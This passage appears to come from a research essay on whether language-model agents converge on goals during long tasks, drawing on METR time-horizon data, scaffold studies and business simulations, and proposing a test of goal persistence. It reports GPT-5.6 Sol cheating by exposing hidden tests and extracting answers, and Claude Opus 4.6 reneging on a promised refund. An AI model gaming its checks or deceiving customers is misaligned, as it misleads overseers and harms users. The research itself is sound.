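This gives a way to look for drift. If agents gradually lost track of their goals, their risk of failure would rise during a task. Failures would then be concentrated in long tasks, and the 80% horizon would be more than 0.32 times the 50% horizon. If the risk fell during a task, the ratio would be below 0.32.

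On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, which is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio is 0.09. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same month, had a shorter 50% horizon of just under three hours but a longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes, a ratio of about 0.19.

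Differences between tasks could produce the same result even if these agents don't become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within every task, but an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and 1 hour on the other half. Averaged over all tasks, its 80% horizon is 40 minutes and its 50% horizon is 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22. Wider differences between tasks lower the ratio further.

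METR's data show such differences. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. The 80% horizons above also fall in or near the range where Fithian found that task length hardly affects success, so a small change in success rate would move them a lot. I would not treat the gap between 27 and 32 minutes as evidence about persistence.

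Even a perfect fit to Ord's model would leave the main question open, because an agent can lower its risk of failure either by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from a larger share of them. Suppose an agent makes one potentially fatal mistake an hour on average and recovers from 90% of these mistakes. It then fails once every ten hours on average, which gives a half-life of 6.9 hours. Recovering from 99% would raise the half-life to 69 hours at the same rate of mistakes. Halving the rate of mistakes instead would only double the half-life.

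Converging on a goal within a task means recovering from mistakes, so it matters whether newer models recover better or only make fewer mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes the growth in time horizon mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which fits the argument from competence. But the time horizon can't separate these two improvements. To do that, someone has to read the agents' records and see how often they made mistakes and recovered.

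### Small gains and old errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested execution without planning. Models had to look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running sum, so they did not have to work out what to do at each step.

Small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If one error ruins the task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. Two models that look nearly identical on a short test can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they can complete, without any difference in their goals. This is a good reason not to treat a sudden rise in time horizons as the appearance of goals.

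The calculation assumes constant accuracy, but Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when their context already contained errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Making the model larger did not remove the effect, but letting it reason before answering did. An optimizer would correct its errors, whereas these models continued the pattern of errors in their context, much as the trading agents continued an earlier run of bad purchases.

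Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, planted a counting error in a model's history. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a long list of records one at a time and numbered each answer. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps. In the follow-up, Serval changed one number in the history to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When the software around the model repeated the true count before every message, the model returned to the true count in all 20 runs, typically after one step.

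The system in the second version recovers from disturbances, but that can't be credited to the model alone, because both versions used the same model. Counting is a trivial task, and Serval says that the experiment does not measure goals. The reminder also came from a program that already had the right answer, which a scaffold for real work seldom has.

### Finishing a task by cheating

A time horizon also depends on what counts as completing a task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same basic scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

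METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measure of the model's ability. The first is probably too low, since the model may have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

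The first row treats the goal as a solution of the kind the task asked for, while the last row treats it as anything the scorer accepts. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the second goal much more reliably than the first. A supporter of convergence could argue that the model was pursuing a passing score, as might be expected from training that rewards outcomes. The scores alone can't establish that, because METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of its tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

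Newer models can succeed at more tasks without pursuing the assigned goal more closely. If they are better at exploiting loopholes and a benchmark counts those exploits as successes, the time horizons it measures will grow even where the models are straying further from what their users wanted.

### Same model, different scaffold

*Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang, Pneg and Wang, 2026) tested two models in six scaffolds each. The three benchmarks covered shopping and travel planning, searching a fixed collection of documents, and repairing software, with a nominal limit of 100 actions per task. The table gives the average success rate across the benchmarks.

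| Scaffold | What it does | GPT-5.6-luna | DeepSeek-v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | alternates reasoning and action | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| COMPASS | separates acting from managing the context | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| TDP | separates planning from acting | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| CUGA | supplies a general agent framework | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| ACON | compresses the history | 22.7% | 27.6% |
| ACG | stores evidence and retrieves what each decision needs | 50.2% | 45.9% |

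The two models score almost the same in ReAct, the simplest scaffold. Changing the scaffold shifts either model's score by more than 40 points, but mostly downward, and the only scaffold that beats ReAct on average is the one Wang, Peng and Wang designed. They had to reproduce one of the other scaffolds themselves. Both models had a success rate of zero on planning in CUGA, which looks more like a poor fit between the framework and the benchmark than a weakness in the models.

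The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model it is used with. On the search tasks, COMPASS succeeded 48% of the time with GPT-5.6-luna and 9% with the DeepSeek model, while ACON succeeded 10% and 48% of the time, respectively. Because a scaffold's effect can vary this much between models, no fixed share of success can be attributed to it.

Summarizing an agent's history may remove a detail that a later decision needs. But a full history can also mislead an agent, as it did the trading agents of Arike and colleagues, so the same deletion could help an agent keep its goal but also stop it from completing the task.

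METR found contrary evidence when it moved to new evaluation software and ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes in the old system and 270 in the new one. GPT-4o had the largest relative difference, with 9.2 minutes in the old system and 6.0 in the new one. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 31-fold in the old system and 45-fold in the new one, so most of that growth must have come from the models.

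These results are compatible. METR compared two competent, fairly simple scaffolds across models that differ enormously in strength, while Wang, Peng and Wang compared very different scaffolds across two models of similar strength. The scaffold can look decisive or irrelevant depending on the range of models and scaffolds compared. METR also picks a suitable scaffold for each new model, so the scaffold is not perfectly constant across its published series.

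### Retries, checks and reminders

Retrying is the simplest way for a scaffold to add persistence. Suppose an agent's failures follow Ord's model, and the scaffold lets it start again up to three times, stopping when a reliable test confirms success. With four attempts, the system needs a 16% chance of success on each to succeed half the time, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. Its 50% horizon becomes 2.65 times as long, with no change to the language model.

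The gain from retrying disappears on tasks that the agent fails every time, as GPT-5 does on a third of tasks in the range METR describes. The gain also depends on how the work is checked. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking their own work without outside information. Running a test supplies that information, unlike asking the model whether it is sure. But if the test has a loophole, retrying until the test passes gives the agent more chances to find it.

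Restating the instructions can cause errors. Serval repeated the full rules of the record-keeping task before every step, and in all eight runs the model made an error in recognizing duplicates within the first 25 steps. Such errors were rare without the repetition. Stating the exact current count, however, had helped a great deal, and Dongre and colleagues found that occasional reminders of the goal kept models somewhat closer to it. A short reminder of the current state may be easier to use than a long copy of the rules, at least for a small model.

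### Running a business

In long business simulations, an agent has to keep one aim through thousands of small decisions. In one of these, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent runs a vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and it can keep notes.

Each of these jobs is easy, yet every model tested failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got caught up in side issues and rarely returned to the job. One agent wrongly concluded that its business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI. The failures did not clearly coincide with the context filling up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

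Later models earn much more. On a second version, which covers a simulated year and starts with $500, Andon Labs reported a final balance of about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.5 and about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The balance depends on both business sense and persistence, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from greater persistence. Claude Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send the money. The prompt had told it to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance, so it was using bad means to pursue a goal it had been assigned.

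### The model or the whole system?

Chen and colleagues think the scaffold is often what limits how long a task an agent can complete, but they also say that measuring how much the model and the scaffold each contribute is an unsolved problem. I think the answer depends on which claim about convergence someone is making.

Convergence in a given deployment is a property of the whole system, not just the model. The same copy of Qwen3-8B either stayed wrong permanently or recovered within two steps, depending on a line of text that another program supplied.

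METR's comparison of GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.5 in the same software is good evidence that the newer model itself has much more of what long tasks require. Part of that seems to be the ability to notice and repair mistakes. Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the study by Sinha and colleagues. Newer models do this reasoning on their own, so a model can now do some work that once needed a scaffold.

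So far, models have mostly gotten better at reaching whatever goal the system supplies. None of these comparisons changed the goal while keeping the model and scaffold fixed, so longer task horizons don't show whether a model would still steer toward the same outcome once the prompt and software stopped directing it there.

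## How a direct test of convergence could be built

Earlier experiments each measured part of convergence. Everitt and colleagues adjusted for ability, Arghal and colleagues changed the starting point, and Menon and colleagues tested whether agents recover from a bad history. None did all three with the same agents. A combined test could make the parcel agent a language model that acts in a simulated city through tools such as a map, a van and a courier service.

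### The target and the ability to reach it

Researchers should write down the target set before the first run. Here it is "the parcel is at the address by noon", and any other outcome, such as a parcel at the depot, counts as a miss. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. Before the model answers, the scoring system determines which of six actions to expect with and without each manipulation. For a convergence test, fixing the outcome is better than fixing the action, because a capable agent may find a route that nobody listed.

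The target should also be hard to reach by accident. In Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn's business game, a model with hardly any goal would have scored about 0.5 out of 1, which left only the upper half of the scale for measuring goal pursuit.

The next step is to measure what the agent can do. Researchers could test map reading and courier booking separately, but they most need to know whether the agent can finish the delivery from wherever a disturbance leaves it. To find out, they can start a fresh copy of the model in that position, with the same instruction and no history. The copy's success rate is only a lower limit on the model's ability, since the copy may not do its best either.

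### Changing the context and disturbing the task

The test should then repeat the same delivery under different conditions. The agent can start from another district at the same distance, read a reworded instruction, or play the tired night-shift clerk. The scaffold can repeat the goal before every step or leave it out. The agent can also take over from another agent that had been leaving parcels at the depot, as in context conditioning. Changing one condition at a time shows which ones matter.

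Halfway through the task, the researchers disturb it, for example by flooding the road ahead or moving the parcel to another van. In Flint's terms, the disturbance has to leave the system inside its basin, so at least some fresh copies must be able to finish the task from that point.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a trained model, unlike a person, can be copied exactly and the copy used as a baseline. In this test, researchers can save the simulation and the agent's context at the halfway point, then continue from there twice, once with the flood and once without. Each condition still needs many runs because sampling is random.

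### Making the outcome worthless

Even an agent that reliably recovers may be acting out of habit. If its history contains 30 deliveries, it may attempt another because that fits the pattern. Psychologists use outcome devaluation to distinguish habits from goal-directed behavior. They train an animal to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for food, and then make the reward worthless. A classic method is to let the animal eat its fill, as *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) mentions. The lever delivers nothing during the test, so the animal can't learn the food's new value by pressing. An animal that pressed to get food should stop, while one that pressed out of habit should continue.

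Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment of this kind with people. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did, but more often kept responding after the researchers told them that some rewards were now worthless.

They also propose a version for AI agents, which has no results yet. One copy of an agent trains briefly on a rewarded action, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The researchers then either tell both copies that the outcome is worthless or, in a separate phase, set its reward to zero without announcing it. If long training creates habits, only the copy that trained longer should keep taking the action. The test may not work, because five attempts to create habits in healthy people through very long training all failed.

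For a language-model agent, the message should report a change in the facts and leave the instruction alone. If the user writes "stop delivering", an optimizer and a model that follows its context will both stop. Suppose instead that the agent has been told to make sure new tenants can get into their flats, and has been sending them keys. A note in the building's log then says that the locks have changed. Sending the old keys no longer serves the goal, although nobody has told the agent to stop. As a control, other runs would get the same note about a different building.

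Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) ran a related test on eight models, including GPT-4, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. In one prompt, room 1 eventually leads to a chest with $10 and room 2 to a chest with $50. The model then reads that someone has dropped it partway along the route from room 1, where it finds that the $10 chest now holds $100. The prompt never describes a walk from the lobby to the $100, so the model has to combine the two pieces of information to choose room 1. In another version, the chests stay the same but the doors in the middle switch destinations.

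In the planning tasks, the models invented impossible routes and got stuck in loops. Those models are several generations old, and the result concerns ability more than habit. The prompt also restates the goal just before the choice by asking which room will make the most money, and a devaluation test should leave that reminder out.

A model can also stick with a goal for too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game adapted from a study of people to measure how much better an alternative goal has to be before a player is as likely to switch as to stay. For an optimal player, that margin is zero. People stayed too long, and so did Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to a similar degree. Other models ranged from one extreme to the other. A test that rewarded only persistence would give its best score to the model most reluctant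 to switch, so a test of convergence should include cases where the right response is to stop.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

In contingency degradation, the outcome keeps its value but no longer depends on the action. Food that used to arrive only after a lever press now arrives just as often without one, so an animal that pressed to get food no longer has a reason to press. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reproduced a known feature of such experiments in a simulated agent, which took longer to reduce its responses the longer it had trained with the reward. A test of language models should therefore compare short and long training histories.

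Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, did something close to this with pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The copies had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a two-turn game. During further training, one copy in each pair usually earned a reward for that answer and seldom for any other. The other copy received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered itself. Over eight pairs, the copies whose answers affected their rewards gave the trained answer in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while the other copies gave it in 634.

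Random choice would have produced the trained answer about 1,024 times, so something must have pushed the twins away from it. This was probably the small penalty for starting with B, which the twins avoided in 2,369 rounds by answering "A, then A". The broken link therefore explains only part of the fall. The change also came from retraining the weights, so it doesn't show whether an agent that has finished training would notice during a task that its actions had become pointless.

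A test could use the key-delivery agent. Its log would start to record that caretakers let every tenant in, whether or not the agent has sent a key. Each delivery would cost €5, because without a cost even an optimizer would have no reason to stop. In control runs, deliveries would cost the same but tenants would still need the keys. An agent pursuing the goal should stop only when the keys are no longer needed. This is much like the test by Kenton and colleagues in which the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse goes.

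In both procedures, the model can infer the answer from the wording, since a note about new locks suggests that something should change. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test that avoids this problem in a maze game. During training, researchers would give feedback by adjusting the model's activations when it lands on certain squares, then test it without feedback. They would later reverse the feedback and test again. A model that had learned from the feedback should now seek the squares it used to avoid. Requiring this is stricter than requiring the model to stop, because a confused agent may also stop.

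### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An older and a newer model each attempt the parcel delivery 20 times in each of five contexts. Halfway through every run, the researchers save the simulation and continue it twice, once with a flooded road and once without. A run counts as recovered if the parcel arrives in both versions.

| Context | Older model: arrived without flood | Older model: recovered | Newer model: arrived without flood | Newer model: recovered |
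|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 15 | 9 | 20 | 13 |
| Reworded instruction | 13 | 8 | 19 | 12 |
| Night-shift clerk | 14 | 9 | 19 | 12 |
| Scaffold without reminders | 12 | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| History of depot deliveries | 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 60 of 100 | 36 of 60 | 90 of 100 | 54 of 90 |

Without the flood, the newer model delivers 90% of parcels and the older model 60%. But both models recover from the flood in 60% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. A researcher who counted only arrivals after the flood would see 54% against 36% and might conclude that the newer model is much better at recovering.

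Suppose that fresh copies, starting at the flooded road, deliver the parcel 65% of the time for the older model and 95% for the newer one. Random actions almost never deliver it, so the capability-adjusted score is the recovery rate divided by the fresh copy's success rate. This score is 92% for the older model and 63% for the newer one. The newer model can nearly always find another way when it starts fresh at the flooded road, but it often fails to do so after completing the first half of the task itself.

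If the newer model had recovered in 81 of its 90 runs, its score would have been 95%, barely above the older model's. The system would reach its target far more reliably after a flood, but nearly all of the improvement would come from ability. Researchers should therefore report both the raw and adjusted recovery rates.

The gap between the best and worst contexts is 45 percentage points for the older model and 30 for the newer one. With only 20 runs per context, chance alone would typically produce gaps of about 25 and 16 points. The success rate of a model that nearly always succeeds also has less room to vary. Most of the remaining gap comes from the history of depot deliveries, the context where the two sides disagree most.

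The difference between the recovery rates also has a margin of error of about 16 points, so a real improvement from 60% to 70% could easily go unnoticed. Some runs would fail the second time even without a flood, and continuing each run twice without one would show how many.

### Ruling out other explanations

The fresh copies control for most but not all of the effect of capability. The newer model's 90 successful runs may include difficult starting points where the older model failed. Comparing recovery only from starting points that both models can handle would remove this difference.

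An agent may also leave the parcel at the depot because it thinks the instruction allows this. To check, researchers can ask several people which final outcomes satisfy the instruction, and rewrite it until they agree. Menon and colleagues mention that an agent might instead interpret an unclear instruction to suit its existing preferences, so some unclear versions are worth keeping for a separate test. If a model resolves many unrelated ambiguities in favour of the same outcome, that outcome may be an unassigned goal.

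Long contexts can reduce performance even when they contain nothing misleading. The history of depot deliveries therefore needs a control of the same length in which the earlier agent delivered every parcel to the right address. If both histories reduce recovery equally, the cause is the length or the change of agent, not the bad example.

Repetition is harder to separate from persistence, because both keep an agent doing the same thing. Devaluation tests this directly. Researchers can also estimate a tendency to repeat from the agent's choices, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does. In simplified form, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to

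exp(β*q* + *bR*)

where *q* is the action's value for the goal and β is how strongly value affects the choice. *R* is 1 if the action is the same as the previous one and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the tendency to repeat. If two actions are equally valuable and *b* is 1, the agent repeats itself 73% of the time. An agent with a high *b* and a low β can look persistent without steering toward anything. The estimate is reliable only if repeating the last action is sometimes the wrong choice.

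Finally, a model may recognize the test. Schulz and Scheuber mention a finding that human participants who work out what result an experiment is meant to show can produce that result. The procedure could also have been described in the model's training data. Momennejad and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4 a reference to the original paper and asking it to explain the experiment and draw its map, which it couldn't do. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since a familiar setup could influence a model that can't describe it.

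A better check is to keep the structure of the test but change the story, tools and wording, and to keep some versions unpublished. Researchers could also tell the model in half the runs that it is being tested. If this changes the results much, they can't assume that the model will behave the same way in ordinary use. If it changes nothing, the model may still have recognized the test without being told, so some tasks should come from records of real work.

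### What the results would mean

Researchers should run the same test on at least three successive models, with the same scaffold for all of them. Testing models with different amounts of post-training would help separate the effect of capability from that of character training. The main views predict different trends:

| Result | Capability brings convergence | Hot mess theory | Context supplies the goal |
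|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, adjusted for ability | rises, or stays near 100% | stays level or falls | stays high only where the context points to the assigned goal |
| Gap between contexts | shrinks, even with a misleading history | may go either way | stays large when the history suggests another goal |
| Where failed runs end | increasingly in one place, whatever the context | in many places | wherever the context points |
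| After devaluation | the agent stops more reliably | varies from run to run | depends on whether the new fact or the old pattern dominates the context |

Convergence and the argument from context both predict success when the instruction is clear and nothing in the context conflicts with it, so those cases can't be used to distinguish between them. The invented newer model would be evidence against convergence within a task, since its adjusted recovery fell. It could support either the hot mess theory or the argument from context, depending on where the undelivered parcels went. If most were at the depot only when the history pointed there, context would be the better explanation.

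To test whether models pursue goals that nobody assigned, researchers would have to vary the assigned goal. Some agents might deliver parcels, others schedule repairs and others sort invoices, with the same extra outcome available in every task, such as wider access to the computer system. Researchers would look for an outcome that agents repeatedly reach in half the tasks, then check whether they also reach it in the other half. They should also include tasks where that outcome is useless or slightly harmful to the assigned goal. If newer models increasingly gained wider access anyway, found another method when the usual one was blocked, and stopped using a method once it no longer gave them any access, that would be strong evidence for convergence on an unassigned goal.
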